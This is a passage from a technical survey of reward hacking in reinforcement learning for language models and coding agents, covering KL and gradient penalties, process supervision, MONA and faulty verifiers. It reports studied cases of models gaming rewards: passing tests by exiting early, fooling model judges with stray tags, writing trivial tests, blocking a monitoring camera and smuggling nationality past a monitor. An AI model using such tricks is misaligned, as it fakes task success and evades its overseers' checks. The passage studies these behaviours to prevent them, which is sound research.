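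None of these quantities gives the developer $a$, $b$ or the angle. To find the peak, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of the true reward at several checkpoints. Suppose maintainers review 200 randomly chosen patches from each checkpoint, and the share they judge sound falls from 80% to 70%. The standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points, so the fall is probably real. A three-point fall could easily be chance, and the developer would need several thousand reviews to be confident that it was real.

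## Limiting optimization with KL penalties and their alternatives

Reviewing enough patches to find the peak of the true reward takes a lot of work, so developers also limit the optimization itself. In RLHF, they usually do this with a KL penalty. Many developers of RLVR systems have dropped that penalty, and researchers have proposed several replacements.

### What the KL penalty does

A reward model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on, which in RLHF usually come from the reference policy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) explains that the KL penalty keeps the policy's answers within the range where the reward model is still reliable.

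When the reward is either 1 or 0, the KL penalty keeps accepted answers in the same proportions to one another. The best policy under the penalty, given by the formula from which DPO starts, multiplies each answer's initial probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so all accepted answers grow by the same factor. Suppose a coding agent initially writes sound patches 10% of the time, patches that pass by exiting early 1% of the time, and failing patches otherwise. With $\beta=0.25$, the factor before rescaling is $e^4$, or about 55. The trained agent writes sound patches 79% of the time and cheats 8% of the time. Cheating is eight times as common as before, but it still accounts for one in eleven accepted patches.

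Li and colleagues describe RLVR at the optimum under a KL penalty as a filter: it changes the share of the agent's outputs that pass, but not the relative proportions of the outputs that pass. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but Moya and colleagues point out that it doesn't limit the direction.

### Why RLVR recipes drop it

Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier can't become inaccurate as the policy moves away from the reference policy, because the verifier isn't trained on the reference policy's answers. Dropping the KL penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

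The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back until the KL divergence was almost zero, and scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, stopped improving. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that leaving out the penalty is common practice and reports no overoptimization or instability as a result. But the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL as projects that kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

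Much of this evidence comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked unusually reliably. DAPO used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, a problem whose answer had the form $(a+\sqrt b)/c$ was changed to ask for $a+b+c$. Test suites are easier to exploit than such checks, and verifiers that are themselves trained models are easier still. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy learned to satisfy a trained verifier with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text. Its measured accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed. The case for dropping the penalty is therefore good when answers can be checked exactly, but weak when the check is any looser.

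### Anchors for an agent without a trusted reference

A KL penalty needs a reference policy, and an agent trained from scratch has no sensible starting policy to use. One option is to use a recent copy of the agent. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) did this in experiments with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Without the penalty, training collapsed when reward came only at the end of the task. Penalizing distance from a recent copy steadies training, but the copy contains no information about what people would find acceptable.

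Another option is to train a model to imitate trusted people and penalize the agent's KL divergence from that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is less safe than it sounds, because an agent can stay close to the imitator while doing things those people would never do. Suppose a human coach never tells an injured user to run, but the imitator, which has seen few injuries, gives that advice a probability of 1%. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the coach.

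Their main theorem extends this to situations that have never come up. A good imitator can't rule out that people would respond to a new event by following some simple new rule, and "maximize the reward from now on" is a simple rule. The KL divergence from switching to it is limited by the length of the shortest programs that describe the reward, the event and one further number. This limit doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved. More training data leaves fewer simple events that are still new, but the improvement is extremely slow.

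The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. When Cohen and colleagues trained an agent against a real language model, they found a milder form of the predicted weakness, which they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when unsure, but no practical version exists yet.

A third option is a simple policy, either hand-written or fitted to ordinary behaviour. It doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as it visits situations where the proxy is reasonably reliable.

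### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, makes that last condition precise by defining a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. Average speed is such a proxy for short journeys while people drive normally, but it stops being one when an agent blocks the side road, as happens in Pan and colleagues' merging task.

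Their bound takes only a few steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and call them $\tilde z$ (proxy) and $z$ (true). Then

$$\tilde z = r\,z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;e,$$

where $e$ is an error with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with $z$. A new policy may visit states where $e$ is high, but its average there can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's:

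$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right],$$

with $\mu(s,a)$ the frequency with which a policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With $r=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain below 0.6 doesn't guarantee any true gain. The proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With $r=0.3$, the agent would need more than 95% of the largest possible proxy gain for the bound to guarantee any true gain.

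The bound leads to a training objective of the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one compares the situations the agent reaches rather than its choices in each situation. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step makes almost the same choices as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty also penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily. Each time the agent takes an action that has become 100 times as frequent, that action adds 99 to the average in $\chi^2$, but only $\log 100$, or 4.6, to the average in the KL divergence.

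The researchers tested this on three of the control tasks that Pan and colleagues used, and on RLHF with a large reward model serving as the true reward. In the glucose task, they used the patient's health as the true reward and included the cost of insulin in the proxy, which is the more natural arrangement. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
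|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Any penalty was far better than none. The ordinary KL penalty prevented disaster in the pandemic and glucose tasks but barely improved on the base policy, and the chi-squared penalty did better in both. These results somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each, and a developer wouldn't have that reward. Training also requires a second network to estimate how the states the agent visits differ from those the base policy visits, and nobody has shown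 that this works for a coding agent whose states are whole repositories.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can also fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

Suppose a trading agent's recorded profit is its true profit plus an error from a faulty price feed. Under the base policy, the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ if it is heavy-tailed, or $e^{-t}$ if it is light-tailed. The agent learns to trigger errors above $t$ with probability $1/t$ and otherwise trades as before.

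| Error to trigger, $t$ | How often | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

In every row, the average recorded profit rises by between 1 and 1.5 points, and the true profit doesn't change. When the errors have a light tail, triggering rarer and larger ones requires more KL divergence, but when the tail is heavy, the required divergence shrinks toward zero. The agent can then raise the average by about 1,500 points by triggering errors above a million one time in a thousand. This requires a KL divergence of only 0.034, so no practical penalty would stop it.

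The proof for policies assumes that the agent's actions alone determine the outcome, as when a language model writes text. A real trading agent doesn't meet this assumption because it can't choose when a price feed fails, unless it finds a way to cause the failure.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if the true reward is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using its best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13.35. Overoptimization still happens with such models, as Gao and colleagues measured, probably because the errors aren't independent of quality.

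Rewards based on profit, watch time or step counts can have this problem, but a pass-or-fail test can't, because no hack earns more than 1. Capping the reward for step counts does little harm, since there is no need to reward a million steps. But if the developer caps the penalty for a trading agent's losses, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Moving the reference during training

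Developers can keep the KL penalty and periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. This leaves the current policy unchanged, whereas Wolf and colleagues returned the policy to its original checkpoint.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fixed reference model can slow learning. In its example, the starting model finds the best answer about once in six tries. Ordinary policy-gradient training steadily raises the average reward, but it also shifts probability to other answers, and the best answer becomes exponentially rare. Progress stalls because the agent almost never sees the best answer. A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare. Resetting the reference model lets the developer use a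 strong penalty for each short stretch of training while still allowing the model to move far from its starting point overall.

That analysis assumes the reward is correct. If the highest-scoring answer is a hack, moving toward it faster doesn't help. After $i$ resets with full optimization in between, the policy is the same as one trained with a fixed anchor and a penalty $i$ times weaker, so resets should protect less against hacking than the original penalty does.

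In practice, resets sometimes offer more. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to summarize posts, with a larger reward model as the true judge. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for the smaller Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smaller Qwen model. They also helped the larger Pythia model, but made no real difference to the larger Qwen model (82.5% against 82.0%). When the researchers varied the strength of a fixed penalty in a Pythia experiment, no setting matched the resets. The formula for the optimum can't explain this, so the cause must lie in the path that training takes.

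### Penalizing steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because they lead training to flat regions, where a small change to the policy hardly changes its reward. They then tried to get the same effect directly. If $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, its gradient $\nabla J$ gives the direction in which reward rises fastest, and the length of the gradient measures how steep the rise is. Their objective is

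$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2 .$$

Training on it requires the gradient of the second term, which would be expensive to compute exactly. They estimate it by taking a small step $\varepsilon$ along $g=\nabla J(\phi)$ and measuring the gradient again:

$$\tfrac12\nabla\lVert g\rVert^2\approx\frac{\nabla J(\phi+\varepsilon g)-g}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second measurement reuses the same answers, so it adds little time. In one of the mathematics experiments, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1%.

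According to the theory, penalizing the gradient favours flat maxima, where similar answers usually get similar proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error, so fewer such gaps mean fewer errors of this kind. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, a smooth proxy, and a true reward that changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. Language models choose discrete tokens, and in mathematics one wrong digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the theory is at best a guide to why the method might work.

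The experiments used Qwen2.5 models and three kinds of reward. For general instructions, the reward came from a model trained on GPT-4.1-nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1-nano also judged the results. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reward came either from rules that checked the answer and its format or from a small language model that graded the response against the correct answer.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
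|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

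The first three rows are win rates and the rest are true accuracy. The judge results are the clearest evidence about reward hacking. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger model ended with almost no correct answers. Both penalties prevented the worst of this hacking, but the gradient penalty left far more correct answers than the other.

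The rule-based results are less direct. Without a penalty, the smaller model concentrated on the easy reward for correct formatting at the expense of accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training without a penalty raised accuracy on the hardest group from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, before it slipped to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues count the focus on easy problems as reward hacking, but it could also be called uneven learning, since the rules still rewarded correct answers.

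This method is one of the few remedies tested on both human-style preferences and automatic checks, and it came out ahead on both. But the models were small, gave single answers and had no sandbox to tamper with. The researchers also warn that the method could make hacking worse if a wrong answer sits in a flat region, which may be true of an early-exit trick that works regardless of the surrounding code.

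### How training on one task affects hacking on another

The filter formula treats each task separately, but in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, shared parameters carried the effect of a reward from one problem to the others. In a simplified version of their analysis, a wrong answer gains on the correct one roughly when

$$\text{share of problems that accept it}\;>\;\text{the agent's current pass rate}.$$

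By this rule, a trick that works in 60% of repositories would become more common while the coding agent passes 40% of its tasks and less common once it passes 80%. The actual turning point varied a great deal between training methods, coming when the wrong answer was accepted on 27% of problems under GRPO and on 7% under plain gradient descent.

To check that shared parameters caused the effect, they gave each problem its own copy of the model, and the effect disappeared. When the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem, the separate copies kept 95.9% accuracy, while the shared model cheated more and got fewer problems right.

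A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference policy, which can lower accuracy. When a different wrong answer earned reward on each problem, training without the penalty nearly eliminated the errors. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 brought them back to their starting share and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. So the penalty is most useful against tricks that work on almost every problem, provided the reference policy rarely uses them. These results come from a model with about 100,000 parameters and planted errors, and nobody has yet measured the same quantities in a large language model.

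### Choosing a brake and deciding when to stop

The choice depends mainly on how the reward can go wrong.

| Reward | Brake to try first | How to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the starting policy's answers | KL penalty, compared with a gradient penalty | Short runs at several strengths, judged by fresh human comparisons |
| Exact check of a final answer | None, or a gradient penalty | Accuracy on held-out problems, grouped by difficulty |
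| Another model's judgement | Gradient penalty, or a KL penalty if that isn't available | A small set of tasks with known answers |
| Test suite | Repair of widespread flaws, then a KL penalty if the reference policy rarely cheats | Hidden tests from a different source |
| Sensor readings or profit over a long task | A cap where extreme values don't matter, and a penalty on the states visited | The correlation between proxy and true reward |

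For the last row, the developer could draw 200 situations from separate runs of the base policy and have experts score them. If the measured correlation is 0.8, the true value could plausibly be as low as about 0.74. Using the lower figure as a precaution raises $\lambda$ only from $0.60\,\tilde\sigma$ to $0.67\,\tilde\sigma$.

Once training is under way, some changes in the curves call for a stop and others for a different setting:

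| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The reward climbs while a held-out check levels off or falls | Stop, and go back to a checkpoint from before they separated |
| The gradient's length rises after it had settled | Pause and read recent work. In Ackermann's judge experiments this coincided with the start of hacking, but a spike just after a reference reset is normal |
| Answers shrink to single characters or fill with odd tags or meaningless text | Stop and repair the verifier |
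| Hard tasks get worse while easy ones hold steady | Stop, or resume from an earlier checkpoint with a gradient penalty |
| KL divergence falls toward zero and progress stalls | Continue with a weaker penalty or a new reference |

A quiet gradient is no proof of honest work, because the gradient is also zero when the agent cheats successfully on every attempt.

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on a check outside the reward, even if later checkpoints earn more reward. The best score among many checkpoints tends to overstate that checkpoint's quality. If 20 checkpoints each produce sound patches 80% of the time, and maintainers review 200 patches from each, the top-scoring checkpoint will appear about five points better than it is. The developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on tasks not used to choose it.

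## Supervising steps when reward depends only on outcomes

KL penalties and early stopping limit how far training goes, but a coding agent still gets only one reward at the end of a long episode. If the tests pass, training reinforces every command the agent ran, including the useless ones. Process supervision rewards individual steps. Researchers have wanted it because it can identify which steps deserve credit, and because it can make an agent safer if a step earns reward only when a person understands why it is a good idea.

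These aims can require opposite designs. A developer can estimate how useful a step was by running many continuations from it and counting how many succeed. But if a step sets up a successful cheat, its continuations succeed too, so this method also gives credit for cheating.

### Early results in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. They counted both wrong final answers and wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. One such solution gave the right number of face masks but included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

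Some of the models were trained directly on whether the final answer was right, and others on a learned reward model. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be right. A process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and is trained on solutions in which people marked the first serious mistake. In every row of the table, a reward model chose among 96 solutions to each problem.

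| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitation did, but those answers were nearly three times as likely to contain a wrong step. The wrong-step rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per model. The 12.4% rate for training on final answers alone could be as low as 2% if both raters had to find the mistake, or as high as 23% if one was enough.

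Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed more often with people's step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, a bad step can increase the reward, as when an agent manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

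*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Each solution's score was the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.25. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem solved 78.2% of a sample from MATH. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

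The large reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Reward models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size. They attribute this to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so learning where an attempt first went wrong is much more informative than learning only that it failed. They conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better.

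Their evidence supports the performance half of that claim. They used the step scores to choose among many answers from a fixed model and never trained a policy on those scores, so the experiment couldn't show what an agent would do to raise them.

### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

The DeepSeek-R1 team tried process reward models early in the project but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's history, lists the team's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole process. The team also dropped searching over partial solutions because the model meant to score them was hard to train.

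Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1* that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable check, they relied on human-made examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They also argue that human solutions can be poor examples of reasoning because they often leave out reflection and checking. If so, approving only steps that resemble a human solution would tend to discourage useful reflection and checking, even in mathematics.

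*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of such hacking. One set-up penalized solutions with many steps, so the policy learned to write a single enormous step, which left the process reward model with nothing to compare. In another case, the policy wrote no real steps. The reward model read from left to right and gave meaningless openings a high score, because that score couldn't reflect the lack of anything useful afterward. Adding a verifiable reward for the final answer helped, but doubling the weight on the process reward made training collapse at step 365 even with the verifier in place.

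Better labels remove some of these errors. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from the proof checker Lean, whereas earlier projects used human annotators or the success of sampled continuations. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned score with a programmed check on each step. It argues that scoring steps with a process reward model brings back the weaknesses that verifiers removed from outcome scoring. It also notes that an agent's individual actions are seldom clearly right or wrong, so developers estimate their correctness from eventual outcomes. Those estimates can help assign credit, but they provide none of the safety that comes from a person understanding the step.

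### Step scores as a fallback

Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, it learns nothing from the reward when they all fail. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts get the same reward with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If an agent solves a task one time in twenty, eight attempts at it will all fail about 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when all the attempts fail. When some attempts pass and others fail, the verifier alone determines the update.

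When every attempt fails, VeriGate gives each step $j$ the sum of the process reward model's scores $r_k$ from that step onward, then compares this sum with the average for the task:

$$c_j=\sum_{k\ge j} r_k,\qquad A_j=\frac{c_j-\bar c}{\sigma_c}.$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in all attempts. Training makes steps with a positive $A_j$ more likely. A stylistic habit that raises every $c_j$ by the same amount does not change any $A_j$, because the mean rises too. But if the scores are positive, an attempt can still gain by adding an easy extra step, which raises the sum for every earlier step.

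The table gives simple averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 24.8% |
| Verifier only, with a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of the step scores, no verifier | 10.0% |
| Separate step scores, no verifier | 21.7% |
| Product of the step scores, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
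| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper reports an improvement of about 20%, but this is an average of relative gains and comes mostly from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. In absolute terms, the method gains three points over ordinary GRPO and about one point over the corrected version. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the gain is 1.6 points, and replacing the verifier with step scores lowered accuracy by only about one point. Restricting when the step scores apply seems to matter more than how the method combines them.

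Scoring policies with a second process reward model, not used in training, helps detect reward hacking. The policy trained on the product of step scores got 0.51 from the reward model used in training and 0.03 from the second one. VeriGate's policy got 0.20 and 0.14. But the two policies had almost the same share of right answers, 1.7% and 1.6%, so it is unclear whether the steps that the second model scored higher were more useful.

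VeriGate improves credit assignment but does not correct a faulty verifier. If one of a coding agent's attempts passes the tests by cheating and the others fail, the reward comes from the verifier, so training reinforces the cheating.

### How MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks

In process supervision, scoring each step isn't enough for safety, because an agent trained on the sum of its step scores can accept a lower score on one step to gain more on a later one. Uesato and colleagues trained one model a step at a time, treating each step as its own episode. They argued that this removes an incentive to tamper, because an action can't earn more reward by changing what the user will approve of later.

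Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the idea into a training method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing tests for a program.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. This prediction is the approval.
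3. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that step using only the step's immediate reward and the approval.
4. The agent takes its next step, and the reward for that step has no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximize everything that follows. MONA maximizes two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]}_{\text{ordinary}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)}_{\text{MONA}}$$

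where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests that its own code must later pass, and it can make them thorough or trivial. The overseer doesn't notice the difference and scores both sets 0.9. The agent's code later earns 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total reward is 1.9, against 1.4 for the thorough ones. MONA rewards the test-writing step with only the overseer's score, which is 0.9 either way, so nothing pushes the agent toward trivial tests even though the overseer missed the problem.

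Potential-based shaping also adds a judgement about how promising a step is, but it keeps the delayed reward and so preserves any hack that earns that reward. MONA removes the delayed reward. Using causal diagrams like those in Everitt's work on tampering, Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's objective gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present step.

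They tested MONA in three environments, each built so that a hack would need more than one step.

| Environment | The hack | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests from a description, then code to pass them | Write correct but trivial tests | Higher measured reward, worse code on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better code on hidden tests |
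| A language model summarizes a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary | Pass on the nationality in a disguised form | Decisions depended on nationality, and the monitor almost never objected | Decisions didn't depend on nationality |
| A simple agent pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in a second box | Learned to block the camera | Pushed in one box, as intended |

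In the first two environments, both methods got the same rewards for each step, and only the training objective differed. The reward for writing tests did not depend on how much of the problem they covered. In the loan task, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, so MONA's fair decisions scored lower. In the third environment, a form of measurement tampering, the agent was more likely to block the camera when it optimized reward further into the future. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimize somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they found a time horizon that worked without hacking.

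These are demonstrations in artificial settings. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the coding task the researchers had to prompt the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. MONA needs steps short enough for the overseer to judge, and it can't remove a goal that the agent acquired elsewhere.

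The main drawback is that the agent can miss good strategies its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. They advise against using MONA on current systems unless even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable, because they think monitoring and repairing the reward are otherwise enough.

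### When approval depends on outcomes

Using actual outcomes to improve the overseer's predictions can bring back the behaviour that oversight was meant to prevent. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of a summary with the result of passing it to a fixed copy of the decision model. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later self, but it learned to coordinate with the copy, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

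They list ways of setting the approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects good steps that only the agent could follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | The prediction may be wrong |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will earn reward and rate it highly |
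| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Uses the real result | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

A simple calculation shows how little outcome information it can take. Suppose the approval gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the overseer's prediction and $\lambda$ to the achieved result. The overseer now slightly prefers thorough tests, at 0.9 against 0.8, and the later results are still 0.5 and 1.0. Trivial tests get the higher approval when

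$$\lambda\,(1.0-0.5)>(1-\lambda)\,(0.9-0.8),$$

which happens once $\lambda$ exceeds one sixth. If the overseer can't tell the two sets apart, any weight above zero is enough. So the protection is weakest against the hacks that the overseer doesn't recognize, which are the ones MONA is for.

In March 2026, an independent researcher published a follow-up to the camera experiment, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). Using data released by Farquhar's team, it confirmed the original finding that a neural network trained in the ordinary way hacked in 91.5% of episodes, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval never did. The follow-up reran a simpler version of the experiment in full, but not the long training runs behind those two figures.

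Heath also replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, equal to the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. The best run had no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. The result shows that learned approval can be hard to train on, but it is little evidence about safety. Nobody has measured how the protection fades across the range from prediction to outcome. The only evidence that it fades is still the loan experiment and the argument about incentives.

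### Seven ways of degrading an exact step check

Process supervision usually has no known correct answers to compare against, so researchers can't measure how inaccurate the score for a piece of reasoning is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, from November 2026, avoids this problem by having its model explain access-control programs that are simple enough to check exhaustively. Each request has ten features, which makes 124,416 possible requests, and the researchers can compute exactly which features determined each decision. An explanation earns reward for citing those features and loses reward for citing irrelevant ones.

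If three features settled the decision and the model cites those three plus five others, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1. The exact reward combines precision and recall into a score of 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision gives the same answer the maximum score.

The researchers trained the same model against the exact verifier and seven kinds of faulty verifier. The true reward started at 0.73. Training with the exact verifier raised it to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another.

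| Fault in the verifier | Selection error (worse explanation ranked higher) | Final true reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 | Nearly every attempt earned full reward, so learning stopped |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 | The model padded its explanations |
| Checks for missing features but not irrelevant ones | 13% | 0.69 | The model padded its explanations |
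| Misreads each citation at random, 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 4%, 14%, 31% | 0.82; 0.68, 0.65; 0.64 | Little harm at 5%, a decline at higher rates |
| Treats related features as the same | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 | Little harm |
| Uses an old policy with one rule missing | 2–4% | 0.88, 0.84 | Little harm |
| Has a language model read the citations | 9% | 0.87 | No measurable harm |

Verifiers that scored too high were the most harmful. They did about 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that scored too low, for the same amount of ranking error and after allowing for training steps that taught the model nothing. A generous verifier rewards flawed strategies that the policy can learn, such as citing everything, while a harsh one mostly fails to reward good attempts. The old policy scored explanations far too low but did little harm because it still ranked them almost correctly.

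When the researchers repeated the work with different software and another model, the effects had the same direction but not the same size. The sufficiency check lowered true reward by 0.22 in the first set of runs and by 0.02 to 0.10 in the second. One model that had shown almost no damage began to pad its explanations after more preparatory training, so a test on a weak model may miss a hack that would appear in a better one.

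The padding model also kept padding its lists on a different task. On real access policies, it cited nearly every feature and still got the highest overall score, because that score happened to favour long lists on those policies. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have chosen the hacked model.

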